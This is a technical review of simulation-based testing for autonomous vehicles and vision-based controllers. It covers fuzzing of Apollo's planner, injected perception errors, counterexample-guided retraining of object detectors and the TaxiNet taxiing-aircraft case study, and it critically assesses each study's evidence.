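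Cheng and colleagues tested Apollo 6.0 on four driving tasks, with five 12-hour runs of each method on each task. BehAVExplor found 16 distinct failures: eight kinds of collision, four of illegal line crossing and four of failure to reach the destination. Without its reward for new behaviour, it found more violations per run on the left-turn task (87.8 against 78.0) but fewer distinct ones (4.6 against 8.0).

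Cheng and colleagues bypassed Apollo's perception in these tests and gave Apollo the true positions of the other vehicles, because LGSVL delivered lidar data late, which caused wrong decisions. The 16 failures therefore come from Apollo's other modules.

### Injecting perception errors

A tester can also corrupt perception's output before it reaches the planner. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, did this at a simulated junction without traffic lights, where a car had to find a gap between five crossing vehicles. They ran 8,695 simulations without injected errors and 9,661 with them. The table shows how each error changed the odds of a collision, which were about 0.01 without injected errors.

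| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to no injection |
|---|---|
| Real vehicle missing | 5.20 |
| Part of the view blocked | 4.92 |
| Positions rotated, as by a misaligned camera | 2.52 |
| Phantom vehicle added | 2.23 |
| Information delayed by 0.29 or 0.58 seconds | 1.81 |
| Wrong distances | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |
| All errors together | 3.09 |

The sizes of these effects depend on how often the errors occurred. In half of the design, a single random draw at the start of each run determined whether the error was present throughout. The probability of an error ranged from 1% to 50% and averaged 18%, so roughly four in five of those runs contained no injected error. The table therefore probably understates the harm an error does when it is present. The controller was also simple and only timed the car's arrival, so the ranking might differ for Apollo.

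This kind of injection can test the mixtures of right and wrong answers that compositional falsification leaves out, but which mixtures it tests depends on how long the errors last. In the other half of the design, the program made a new random draw every 14.5 milliseconds. Even at a probability of 50%, an object almost never disappears for a full second, because that would take 69 such draws in a row. The experiment therefore covers rapid flicker and errors that last the whole run, but very few disappearances that last a second or two, like the one in the pedestrian example. A search could choose the start and length of each error instead. Nascimento and colleagues describe an earlier tool, FADE, that combines faults in camera and lidar data with a guided search.

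### Testing the planner

Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) built the seeds for *SafePlanner* from the code of Apollo 7.0's planner. The planner classifies each situation as one of 14 "scenes", such as following a lane or stopping at a stop sign, and the code allows 80 transitions between scenes, including staying in the same scene. They could test 30 of these transitions on the available maps. They combined those 30 with manoeuvres by one other vehicle to get 712 seeds, and a genetic algorithm generated 20,635 tests from the seeds. A run failed if the car collided, stood still for too long or did not complete its mission.

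The tests produced 520 failures. Kim and colleagues used Apollo's internal messages and the simulator data to group them into 156 cases, then grouped those by hand into 15 causes. One cause was a missed lane change. The planner allows a change only if the centres of the two lanes are less than 3.8 m apart, which is half the width of each 3.5 m lane plus a 0.3 m margin. On the test map the measured distance was 3.88 m, so the car stayed in its lane and missed its turn without warning the driver.

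Kim and colleagues patched four of the 15 causes, and the corresponding failures disappeared. This is better evidence of a correct diagnosis than the judgement of people watching recordings. At least 407 of the 520 failures involved no collision. In these, the car stopped permanently or failed to complete its mission, though a stranded car can still be dangerous.

SafePlanner targets the planner but runs all of Apollo. In one type of collision, perception did not reliably detect a stopped car until it was about 20 m away, and the planner then failed to brake as hard as it could. With true positions as input, as in the BehAVExplor tests, the planner would have received the stopped car's position earlier and might have passed the test. Full-stack tests can reveal such combinations of faults, but they make it harder to attribute a failure to one module.

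### Scenarios from language models

Mutation changes a script without using any knowledge of what makes traffic dangerous. A language model can propose a situation, such as a cyclist emerging from behind a bus, and write the code for it. ChatScene, by Zhang, Xu and Li (2024), generates such code in Scenic. For cars trained by reinforcement learning, its scenarios raised the collision rate by 15% compared with earlier methods of generating dangerous scenarios. In *LLM-attacker* (2025), by Mei, Nie and colleagues, several language-model agents choose which vehicle in a recorded traffic scene should become the attacker, and a conventional optimiser then computes its path. The paper reports that this produced more dangerous scenarios than other methods. A driving system trained on them had half the collision rate of one trained on normal traffic.

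These gains are in collision rates, not distinct failures, and the comparisons did not include the Apollo fuzzers. The BehAVExplor experiment without the novelty reward shows that a method can produce more violations while finding fewer kinds. To show an advantage over fuzzing, a language-model generator would have to find more distinct failures in the same driving software within the same time.

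### Counting distinct failures

Each group has its own definition of "distinct", and for the tools in this table a person made the final decision.

| Tool | System | Budget per method | Distinct failures | Baselines | How duplicates were removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | Apollo 3.5 | 200 hours, all types found within 20 | 5 | Adaptive stress testing 2, random 1 | By hand, by trajectory and cause |
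| BehAVExplor | Apollo 6.0 without perception | 240 hours | 16 | AV-Fuzzer 12, random 10, SAMOTA (a search using surrogates) 8 | By hand, by the car's behaviour and cause |
| SafePlanner | Apollo 7.0 | 9 hours | 10 | Random 4, versions with one part removed 7 each | By internal messages, then by hand |

The 15 causes SafePlanner found come from its full set of tests, and the 10 in the table come from a separate nine-hour comparison. Kim and colleagues did not compare it with other fuzzers, because they thought the tests differed too much in scope.

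In its own evaluation, AV-Fuzzer found five types of failure and random testing found one, but in the evaluation by Cheng and colleagues the counts were 12 and 10. On the lane-following task, random testing found more distinct failures per run, 4.4 against 3.6. Cheng and colleagues used a different version of Apollo and different roads, and ran it without the perception module, among other changes. They also counted illegal lines and missed destinations, which AV-Fuzzer's score was not designed to find. In *SimADFuzz* (2024), AV-Fuzzer found 3 distinct violations in six hours, against 35 for the new tool, 26 for TM-Fuzzer and 18 for DriveFuzz. Only four of the 35 were collisions. A tool's lead in its own paper is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on another system.

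### Was the crash avoidable?

The main objection to these results is that a fuzzer can cause a crash that no driver could prevent. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 25 m to stop even when braking at 8 m/s², so braking alone cannot prevent a collision if another vehicle pulls out and stops 15 m ahead. The other vehicles may also behave in ways no real driver would. For example, AV-Fuzzer allows them target speeds of up to 41 m/s (148 km/h).

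One remedy is to include fault in the oracle. AV-Fuzzer counts a crash only if the car failed to keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front or to yield to one with the right of way. Li and colleagues also reviewed the crashes and judged all of them avoidable, but some of these judgements are debatable. In one case, the vehicle ahead of Apollo hit a stationary car and stopped at once. Apollo was travelling at 41 km/h and began to brake 7.3 m away, but it needed 8.75 m to stop. Braking about 0.13 seconds earlier would have prevented the crash, and steering into a free lane might have too. Whether this counts as Apollo's fault depends on how large a gap and how fast a reaction the tester expects.

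Another remedy is to restrict the scenarios. Kim and colleagues start each test with safe distances and speeds, and include only one other vehicle, which travels in the same direction as the car being tested. This excludes many absurd situations, but it also excludes the scenario in which Apollo mistook two cars side by side for one.

In *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Calò, Arcaini and colleagues (2020) follow a collision with a search for other path planner settings that avoid it in the same scenario. If they find any, the crash was avoidable and the original settings were at fault. Otherwise, a different planner might still have avoided it.

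Some failures come from the test setup. *DriveFuzz* found 30 new bugs in two driving systems, Autoware and CARLA's Behavior Agent, and three more in the CARLA simulator itself. Apollo's modules can slow down after running for a long time, so Cheng and colleagues restarted them regularly and replayed every failed scenario. Replaying a scenario exposes one-off glitches but not simulator errors that occur every time, so some testers repeat failures in a second simulator.

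Strict filters can also discard useful cases. In the first type of crash that AV-Fuzzer found, a vehicle overtakes Apollo, cuts in closely and slows down. A filter that assigns fault to whichever vehicle cuts in would remove this crash from the results. But human drivers often anticipate this manoeuvre and brake early. Li and colleagues point to a similar real collision in Fremont, California, between a Tesla and a Pony.ai test car.

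## Does retraining on counterexamples make the perception better?

When a fuzzer traces a failure to a rule in the planner, such as Apollo's 3.8 m limit for lane changes, a programmer can rewrite the rule. If a neural network fails on images of traffic cones in front of an orange car, there is no such rule to rewrite. An engineer has to retrain the network on different data, and the images it got wrong are an obvious choice.

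Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, turned this idea into a procedure that later became part of VerifAI. It tests the perception component alone, without simulating any driving:

1. A sampler picks a scene from the semantic feature space.
2. An image generator draws the scene and supplies the correct label.
3. The detector processes the picture, and the program compares the result with the label.
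4. If the detector was wrong, the program saves the picture for training and adds a row to the error table.
5. Once there are enough counterexamples, the engineer adds them to the original training set and retrains the detector. The search can then start again on the new detector.

The detector's output is a set of boxes, each meant to enclose one car. A box $B$ counts as correct if it overlaps a true box $A$ closely enough:

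$$\frac{\text{area}(A\cap B)}{\text{area}(A\cup B)} > 0.5.$$

A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a third of its width scores exactly 0.5 and fails. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of cars it finds. A picture is a counterexample if either falls below 0.75. The pictures contain one to three cars, so missing a single car always makes a picture a counterexample. One false box does the same in a picture of one or two cars, but not in a picture of three if the detector finds them all, because its precision is then exactly 0.75.

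### Program synthesis and hard-example mining

Dreossi and colleagues describe the loop as an instance of counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a way of writing programs automatically. A synthesiser proposes a program that works on a few examples. A checker looks for an input on which the program violates its specification, and the next proposal has to handle that input too. Suppose the program should return the larger of two numbers, and the only example is (5, 2). "Return the first number" works on that example, but the checker finds that it fails on (1, 3). The process ends when the checker proves that no failing input exists.

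Retraining provides neither of these guarantees. A retrained network may still get some of its own training images wrong, and failures may remain even after a sampler stops finding them.

Hard-example mining is an older machine learning technique related to counterexample-guided retraining. An engineer trains a detector, runs it on labelled pictures, collects its mistakes and trains it again with more emphasis on them. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, note that most successful object detectors used a version of this technique. Their method selects hard examples continuously during training.

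Mining can only choose from pictures already collected, whereas an image generator can make a missing one, such as a white car at night. Mining has the advantage that it can use real pictures, but it tends to pick out those with wrong labels, because a good detector's output doesn't match those labels. A generator that places the cars itself avoids this problem because their positions are known.

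### The 2018 experiment

The detector was squeezeDet, a network designed for real-time use in cars. The generator pasted pictures of cars onto pictures of roads, using 36 car models and 35 backgrounds. It built each scene from fourteen numbers that set the background, the model and position of up to three cars, and the picture's brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. For each background, a user had marked where cars could stand and specified how large they should look there.

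Dreossi and colleagues trained squeezeDet on 1,500 random pictures. On another 750 random pictures, its precision was 0.985 and its recall 0.984. They then collected 1,500 counterexamples with each of four sampling methods, added half of each collection to the training set and kept the other half for testing. A fifth test set mixed counterexamples from all four methods. For comparison, they trained a detector with ordinary augmentation, which cropped, mirrored and blurred half of the original pictures. The table gives averages over the five test sets.

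| Training data | Precision | Recall | Time to find one counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 0.600 | 0.717 | |
| With ordinary augmentation | 0.649 | 0.762 | |
| With random counterexamples | 0.745 | 0.863 | 30 s |
| With random counterexamples kept a minimum distance apart | 0.750 | 0.860 | 55 s |
| With Halton counterexamples | 0.761 | 0.850 | 92 s |
| With cross-entropy counterexamples | 0.761 | 0.779 | not reported |

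The original detector's precision fell from 0.985 to 0.617 on the randomly sampled counterexamples because this set contains only pictures that the detector got wrong. Comparing the retrained detectors is more informative. Ordinary augmentation raised the average precision by 4.9 points, and retraining on counterexamples raised it by 14 to 16.

Dreossi and colleagues favour the Halton sequence and attribute its performance to the diversity of its pictures. They report that it raises recall by 14.6 points, but the values in their table give 13.3. By those values, random sampling gives the highest recall and takes a third of the time per counterexample.

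### Would any new pictures have helped?

The experiment lacks a comparison with adding 750 new random pictures to the training set without checking whether the detector gets them wrong. In another part of the study, random sampling found 103 counterexamples in 10,000 tries, so 750 random pictures would include only about eight. The random pictures would probably help less than 750 counterexamples, but nobody measured the difference. Ordinary augmentation can't replace this comparison, since its cropped and blurred copies show the same cars on the same roads.

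Retraining alone may account for part of the gain. A second detector, trained on the same 1,500 pictures from different random starting weights, would make somewhat different mistakes, so it would do better on the first detector's failures without having learned anything new. The detector with ordinary augmentation had this advantage too and gained only 4.9 points, so this effect is unlikely to explain a 14-point gain. Longer training may also have contributed. Every detector trained for 65 passes through its data, so adding 750 pictures to the original 1,500 also increased the number of training steps by 50%.

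*Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) compares retraining on synthetic pictures that had caused failures with two controls, further training on 900 original pictures and further training on synthetic pictures that nobody had checked for failures. The paper calls the results of failure-aware retraining promising, but the test covers only one detector and a small set of original pictures.

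A second limitation of the 2018 experiment is that the same generator produced the training and test pictures. Dreossi and colleagues did this on purpose, so that differences between data sources would not affect the comparison. But the generator used so few cars and roads that the detector may have learned what particular cut-outs look like on particular backgrounds. The experiment shows an improvement on this generator's pictures, but it does not show whether the detector would find more cars on a real road.

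### Later rounds

Dreossi and colleagues also repeated the loop. In every round, they used random sampling and tried four different numbers of added counterexamples. The table shows the precision of the version they carried forward from each of the first two rounds, and of the best version from the third.

| Detector | Ordinary test set | First counterexamples | Second counterexamples | Third counterexamples |
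|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.985 | 0.696 | | |
| After round 1 | 0.988 | 0.820 | 0.592 | |
| After round 2 | 0.990 | 0.865 | 0.822 | 0.531 |
| After round 3 | 0.997 | 0.838 | 0.810 | 0.879 |

On the ordinary test set, the share of wrong boxes fell from about 1.5% to 0.4%. This is good evidence that the detector improved, because nobody selected those pictures for being difficult. Here too, some of the gain may come from having a larger training set.

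Finding the counterexamples took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third. Dreossi and colleagues stopped the fourth round after more than 50 hours. They call the growing effort an informal measure of increasing assurance. This is reasonable when scenes are sampled at random from a fixed set, because each counterexample takes longer to find as failures become rarer. The assurance covers only scenes that this generator can produce.

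The last round, round 3, also undid some earlier improvements. All four versions it produced had lower precision on the first and second sets of counterexamples than the detector from round 2. The weakest scored 0.711 on the first set, down from 0.865. Program synthesis avoids this because each new program must be correct on all earlier counterexamples.

### Reading the error table

The error table is meant to show what the failures have in common. Some columns are features that the sampler sets directly, such as brightness or the position of a car. Others, such as the colour of the car in the chosen picture, describe the result. The analysis treats features with a natural order, such as brightness, separately from those without one, such as the background.

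For features without an order, the program finds the combinations that occur most often. In one table of 500 counterexamples, 13 showed a forest road with a white car facing away from the camera and the other cars facing towards it. Dreossi and colleagues conclude that the detector misses white cars driving away on forest roads. Whether 13 is a lot depends on how common such scenes are among all the pictures. If one in forty fits the description, chance alone would produce about 13 in 500, but if only one in a thousand does, 500 pictures would normally contain none or one, and 13 would be striking.

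For ordered features, the program uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the counterexamples are most spread out. If $a$ is the list of ordered features for one counterexample, the first principal component is the list of weights

$$w=\arg\max_{\lVert w\rVert=1}\ \mathrm{Var}(w\cdot a).$$

According to Dreossi and colleagues, a small weight means that the detector is sensitive to the feature, and a large weight means that the failure occurs regardless of the feature's value. This rule makes sense in a simple case, such as a detector that fails whenever the brightness is below 0.2, wherever the car stands. The failures then cover all positions but only a narrow range of brightness, so position gets a weight close to 1 and brightness, which causes the failures, gets a weight close to 0.

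The paper doesn't apply its rule consistently. In the table of 500 counterexamples, the largest weights were for the first car's sideways position (0.74), brightness (0.45) and contrast (0.44), and the paper concludes that the detector is not robust to changes in these features. By the paper's own rule, the large weight for position means that the detector is robust to changes in position. A later analysis gave similar weights (0.77 for position, 0.44 for brightness, 0.33 for contrast and 0.28 for sharpness), but there the paper follows the rule and concludes that the detector is more sensitive to changes in the image than to where the cars are.

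The rule can also mislead. If two features are unrelated to the failures and vary equally, the first component can point in any direction between them, and one may get a small weight by chance. Comparing the failures with the scenes the detector got right would be safer, for instance by calculating the failure rate at each level of brightness. The program has already generated those scenes, so this needs no extra tests.

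Even so, the table helped find more failures. When Dreossi and colleagues restricted the sampler to the car models, backgrounds and other values that the analysis had picked out, it found 329 counterexamples in 10,000 tries. Random sampling found 103, random sampling with a minimum distance found 96, and Halton sampling found 287. The restricted sampler found about three times as many as random sampling, but only about 15% more than Halton sampling.

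The detector reached about the same accuracy after retraining on 250 pictures from the guided search as it did after retraining on 750 random counterexamples. But in the first round of the repeated-loop experiment, a third as many random counterexamples were also enough, since about 255 gave a precision of 0.820 and 750 gave 0.800. This suggests that the guided pictures were no more useful than random ones.

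The 2019 version of VerifAI, by Dreossi and colleagues, offers three ways to choose training pictures using the error table. A user can draw rows at random, select the rows most similar to each other, or generate new pictures from the principal components.

### Targeted and untargeted training data

More recent studies include controls that the 2018 experiment lacked. In *Synthetic Augmentation for Data-Scarce Object Detection*, Félix, Dehban and Ventura (2026) compared ways of choosing which images to generate for training YOLOv7, a widely used object detector. They used six real-image datasets, including road traffic, underwater scenes and MRI scans. They trained each detector on 200 real images plus 50, 100 or 200 images in which a diffusion model had redrawn an object.

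One strategy favoured objects that the detector handled badly. It gave each class $c$ the weight

$$W_c = 0.5\,(1-\mathrm{AP}_c) + 0.5\,C_c,$$

where $\mathrm{AP}_c$ is the detector's average precision on that class and $C_c$ is a measure of how often it confuses the class with others. A class with an average precision of 0.4 and a confusion rate of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.4, four times that of a class with values of 0.9 and 0.1. The program multiplied this weight by a score for how under-represented the object's size, shape and position were in the training set.

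This strategy raised the mean average precision (mAP, a standard detection score between 0 and 1) by an average of 0.010 over the 18 combinations of image set and number of added pictures. Choosing objects at random raised it by 0.029. The comparison doesn't prove that random choice is better, because results varied widely between training runs. On one of the six image sets, the standard deviation of the change was more than 0.3. Félix and colleagues also targeted weak classes rather than individual failures. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that data aimed at a detector's weaknesses must help more than randomly chosen data.

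Two studies of end-to-end driving networks, which plan a path directly from camera images, found the opposite. In *CorrectAD*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected cases in which the planned path led to a collision. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, diagnosed each failure and described the data that might correct it. The program then searched the training set for similar scenes and gave their layouts to a video generator, which produced new clips for retraining.

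On real recordings from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, the driving network UniAD had a collision rate of 0.31%. Adding random duplicates of existing data raised the rate to 0.35%, adding untargeted generated clips left it at 0.31%, and adding targeted clips lowered it to 0.19%. In this test, the improvement came from the targeting. For a second network, VAD, the rate fell only from 0.22% to 0.20%.

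The evidence is limited because collisions in these recordings are rare. UniAD's collision rate for plans three seconds ahead fell from 0.71% to 0.42%, which would be a drop from roughly 36 collisions to 21 across about 5,000 test moments. The networks also never controlled a car, so the test can't show how small errors accumulate.

In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in closed-loop tests. For each of two planners, they generated 50 scenes in which another vehicle moves to hit the car. Rendering video for every attempt would have taken too long, so they fed true positions into a copy of the planner's planning layers and rendered only the finished scenes. They labeled each scene with a safe path, discarding the 15% of attacks for which no path left 4 m of clearance after a one-second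 reaction time.

The table shows collision rates in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator built from real recordings. Every retrained planner received 50 scenes.

| Added scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recovery from a disturbed path | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming cars | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Near misses aimed at no particular planner | 19.1% | 38.8% |
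| Attacks on the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Attacks on the planner itself | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Both planners improved most when retrained on their own failures. Part of the advantage over the scripted scenes comes from better labels. When Seyam and colleagues labeled the scripted scenes with the same kind of safe path, DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 34.3% to 30.8%, still far above the 19.2% it reached after retraining on its own failures. Some of these failure scenes were not strictly counterexamples, since the original planners hit the attacker in only 32 and 26 of their 50 scenes.

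In this retraining, Seyam and colleagues adjusted only the planning layers and left the perception layers unchanged, because the network had detected the other vehicle in about 96% of the collisions before retraining. Their definition of "detected" is generous. It requires a recall of only 0.5, so a vehicle missed in half the images still counts as detected. With a threshold of 0.7, the share of collisions in which the vehicle was detected was 89% for DiffusionDrive and 93% for SparseDrive. For planners like these, retraining the detector on its mistakes would prevent few of the collisions.

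### Forgetting

Training a network on new examples changes the same weights that produced its old answers, so its performance on earlier tasks can drop sharply, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. The usual protection is to keep the old data in the training set. The 2018 experiment did this, and accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed about the same or improved. Seyam and colleagues repeated their 50 scenes until the scenes made up about 14% of the training data, and used normal driving for the rest. On ordinary recordings, the collision rates of both planners stayed about the same or fell slightly, but SparseDrive's average distance from the human driver's path rose from 0.61 to 0.67 m.

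Training that helps at first can cause forgetting if it continues too long. *MindDrive* (2025) improves a driving network by reinforcement learning in simulation and got its best results after two passes. With more passes, the share of routes completed successfully fell from 55% to 45%, which the paper attributes to catastrophic forgetting. *VILTA* (2026) alternates difficult and normal scenarios during training and reports that its agent does better than others in difficult traffic and about as well in normal traffic.

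*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) reports that its agent completed 77% of the route in normal traffic, against 67% for an agent trained with CAT, an earlier adversarial method. Both agents had trained on attacks, so the comparison shows which method led to better driving in normal traffic. It doesn't show whether either agent forgot anything, because that would require knowing how well the agent would have driven without that training.

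*From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) uses a more suitable baseline, an agent trained only on replayed traffic. That agent crashed in 18.7% of normal scenarios and 40.3% of adversarial ones. An agent also trained on attacks crashed in 11.8% and 31.4%, respectively. The training program selected attacks that the car could escape, and used the agent's predicted chance of success to decide which to practise next. Here, training on attacks also reduced crashes in normal scenarios, though only in simulation.

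### Gains on real pictures

A detector that improves on generated pictures may have learned about the generator rather than about cars, as *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) demonstrates. Accuracy on real pictures generally fell once synthetic pictures made up more than 25 to 50% of the training set. With synthetic pictures only, the mAP (on a scale of 0 to 100) was 28 to 30 with Flux.2 Dev and 55 with Qwen. The paper attributes the low scores to overfitting to small flaws in the generated pictures that real pictures do not have.

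The choice of generator also matters in targeted retraining. When Ma and colleagues replaced their video generator with an older one, Panacea, UniAD's collision rate was 0.27% instead of 0.19%. Seyam and colleagues are partly protected against overfitting to a generator because NeuroNCAP creates its images differently from the model that rendered their training scenes. But both rely on nuScenes recordings, so the test doesn't cover streets or cameras unlike those in the dataset.

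Extra training can also make synthetic data look more useful than it is. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* that earlier studies often trained first on synthetic images and then on real ones, for twice as many passes as the real-only baseline. When they doubled the baseline's training too, it reached 38.4 mAP on real nuScenes images, compared with 38.1 for the best earlier synthetic method. Their own method inserts 3D models of objects into real video. Adding 420 of these samples to 28,130 real ones raised the score from 34.5 to 36.1 with normal training, but only from 38.4 to 38.7 with doubled training.

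Gains this small are common. *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025) tested a detector for warehouse pallets and found that adding synthetic pictures to a few real ones improved it modestly, sometimes by no more than the variation between training runs. In the study by Félix and colleagues, the version chosen on validation data improved the detector on four of the six sets of real test images and made it worse on two. The largest loss, 2.8 points, was on road traffic.

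## What happened when the whole cycle was applied to a taxiing aircraft?

The 2018 augmentation experiment retrained a detector that was not used to steer a vehicle. Two years later, Fremont and colleagues at Berkeley, Santa Cruz and Boeing applied the whole cycle to a taxiing aircraft. They searched for failures of the closed-loop system, diagnosed them, retrained the network and tested the closed-loop system again.

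### The TaxiNet system

TaxiNet is an experimental prototype that Boeing built for a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. It steers an aircraft along a runway on the ground. A camera on the right wing faces forward, and from each picture a neural network estimates how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A handwritten controller turns these two numbers into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. If $d$ is the sideways distance in metres, this is

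$$\mathbf{G}\,(d \le 1.5).$$

To get more varied tests, the team let many runs start up to 8 m from the centreline. About four in five of these starts break Boeing's requirement immediately, so the team relaxed it. Within 10 seconds the aircraft must come within 1.5 m of the centreline, and it must then stay there until the run ends after 30 seconds:

$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}\,\mathbf{G}\,(d \le 1.5).$$

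The robustness value of this formula simplifies. "Eventually" takes the best moment in the first 10 seconds from which to start checking "always". Waiting longer leaves fewer moments to check, so the best choice is always to wait the full 10 seconds, and

$$\rho = 1.5 - \max_{10\le t\le 30} d(t).$$

A perfect run scores +1.5, and a run in which the aircraft strays 4 m from the centreline after 20 seconds scores −2.5 or less. The first 10 seconds aren't scored, so an aircraft that ran off the edge after 5 seconds and was back on the centreline after 10 would pass. This is a good reason to count runway departures separately, as the team did. All the success rates below are for the relaxed requirement.

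Boeing did not tell the Berkeley researchers which pictures it had used for training, so they could not aim their tests at known gaps. After drawing their first conclusions, they learned how Boeing had trained the network. They then trained their own copy and repeated the experiments. The published figures come from this copy. According to Fremont and colleagues, its results were qualitatively the same as the original network's.

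### Four thousand random runs

A Scenic program described the semantic feature space, which had six dimensions. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) includes a slightly updated version of the program.

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Sideways starting position | up to 8 m left or right of the centreline |
| Starting distance along the runway | 0 to 2,000 m |
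| Starting direction | up to 30° to either side |
| Time of day | 6 am to 6 pm |
| Clouds | six types, from clear to stormy |
| Rain | none in two thirds of runs, otherwise 25% to 100% |

The team included rain only with cloud types that can produce it, and started it at 25% because the flight simulator, X-Plane, did not seem to draw lighter rain. They had also varied the position and look of a tyre mark on the runway, but dropped the mark when they found it had almost no effect.

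The aircraft met the relaxed requirement in 55.2% of just over 4,000 random runs, about 33 hours of simulated taxiing, and left the runway in 9.1%. Because 44.8% of runs violated the requirement, ten random runs would have a 99.7% chance of including at least one violation, so an active sampler would have added little at this stage.

The sampling error on the 55.2% is only about 1.5 percentage points, but the figure applies to this scenario, in which a third of the runs had rain and most runs started well away from the centreline. An aircraft that starts on the centreline in fair weather might do much better.

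### Dim light, a crossing runway and a shadow

VerifAI saved the scene and the robustness value of every run, including the successful ones. There were only six features, so the team could look for patterns by plotting the robustness value against each one and did not need principal component analysis.

Almost every run in the late morning met the requirement, but in the early morning the aircraft consistently failed to follow the centreline. Fremont and colleagues attribute this to dim light.

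Performance was similar along most of the runway, but the aircraft veered off completely when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 m. The robustness value for those starts was around −30, so by the formula above the aircraft ended up more than 30 m from the centreline. The airport map shows another runway crossing at about 1,450 m, and the simulated pictures show neither the centreline nor the edge markings there. About 7.5% of the starts fall in this stretch, so the crossing may account for a large part of the 9.1% of runs that left the runway, but these starts make up at most a sixth of all the failures.

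The effect of clouds was harder to explain. At 8 am the aircraft did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did much better. Too much brightness could not explain the worse performance under a clear sky at 2 pm, because the system worked very well at noon, the brightest time of day. Comparing pictures from different hours, the team noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter.

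To test this explanation, they wrote a new scenario with a clear sky and a fixed starting position, in which only the time of day varied. They ran it once as usual and once with shadows switched off in X-Plane. The robustness value fluctuated strongly during the afternoon in the first run, but these fluctuations disappeared when shadows were off. This comparison is much better evidence than a pattern in a plot, and the traffic cone test lacked such a check. X-Plane removed all shadows, not just the aircraft's, but an open runway has few others.

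These causes do not explain every failure. Some runs failed at good times of day and on good stretches of runway, for example when the aircraft started at an extreme angle or far from the centreline.

### Replacing the network with the true position

The aircraft's failures could have come from the network or the controller. To find out which, Fremont and colleagues reran the counterexamples, giving the controller the true offset and heading from the simulator instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft then met the relaxed requirement every time, so the team concluded that the network's wrong estimates had caused all the failures.

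Compositional falsification begins with this kind of simulation. In the taxiing study, it was run at the end to diagnose the counterexamples, and it took only one extra run for each one checked.

The clean result depends partly on the starting positions, because the team had set their ranges so that the aircraft could always reach the centreline within 10 seconds. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, made a similar comparison for another version of the taxiing system, with starts up to 11 m from the centreline on a runway whose edge is at 10 m. They estimated the set of all starting states from which the aircraft leaves the runway, once with the real network and once with an ideal network that always outputs the true state. The unsafe set was smaller with the ideal network but not empty, because an aircraft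 that starts near the edge and points outwards can't turn back in time even with perfect state estimates. The real network's errors therefore explain only the additional unsafe states.

The controller may also be worth changing, even when every failure disappears once it receives the true position instead of the network's estimate. A controller that ignored sudden jumps in the estimate, or slowed the aircraft when the estimates became erratic, might have avoided the failures despite the same errors.

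### Retraining on the whole scenario

The team first tried the simplest form of retraining. They drew new scenes at random from the Scenic program they had used for falsification, took one picture of each, and trained a new network on these pictures alone. They kept the size of the training set and the training settings the same as for the original network. In about 4,000 test runs, the new network met the relaxed requirement 82% of the time and left the runway 3.9% of the time. For a network trained on scenes from the Halton sequence, the figures were 83% and 0.6%. Performance no longer dropped in the early morning and in the sunny afternoon, and was about the same all day under every type of cloud.

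The team generated these training pictures without selecting for cases where the old network had failed. It had written the scenario before the first test run, so anyone with the program and the simulator could have produced the same pictures without looking for counterexamples. Falsification showed that the original network was inadequate, and the same kind of test measured the improvement. The improvement most likely came from training on pictures that covered the test conditions more evenly than the original set had.

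The comparison also favours the new networks, because the same program produced their training pictures and their test runs, on the same runway and in the same simulator. The original network had been trained on pictures that Boeing chose. Part of the rise from 55% to 82% may therefore come from training conditions that matched the test, rather than from a better general ability to find the centreline. A test on a second runway would have helped to separate the two effects.

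The difference between 82% and 83% is within sampling error, but the drop in departures from 3.9% to 0.6% is not. Fremont and colleagues don't explain the drop. Evenly spread pictures may have filled gaps that random sampling left. The team reports only one network of each kind, so a luckier training run could also be the reason.

### Retraining on the failures

The crossing runway remained a problem even for the network trained on Halton scenes. The team therefore changed the scenario to produce more pictures from the stretches where the aircraft did badly, including the start of the runway.

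| Distance along the runway | Share of scenes in the broad scenario | Share in the specialised scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 0–400 m | 20% | 35% |
| 400–1,200 m | 40% | 10% |
| 1,200–1,600 m | 20% | 50% |
| 1,600–2,000 m | 20% | 5% |

A network trained on this set met the requirement in 86% of runs and left the runway in 0.5%. It did much better near the crossing, although the aircraft still typically strayed several metres from the centreline there. On the rest of the runway it did worse than the two networks trained on the broad scenario, probably because the two stretches with reduced shares make up 60% of the runway but now supplied only 15% of the pictures.

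An engineer had to read the plots to design this specialised scenario. The team also tested whether the cross-entropy method could find the difficult stretches automatically, starting from the broad scenario and using the network with the 82% success rate. After about 1,200 runs, the method placed 79% of the starts between 1,400 and 1,600 m, 16% between 1,200 and 1,400 m, and 5% in the first 200 m. The broad scenario would have placed 10% in each. These are the same stretches where the plots show the worst performance.

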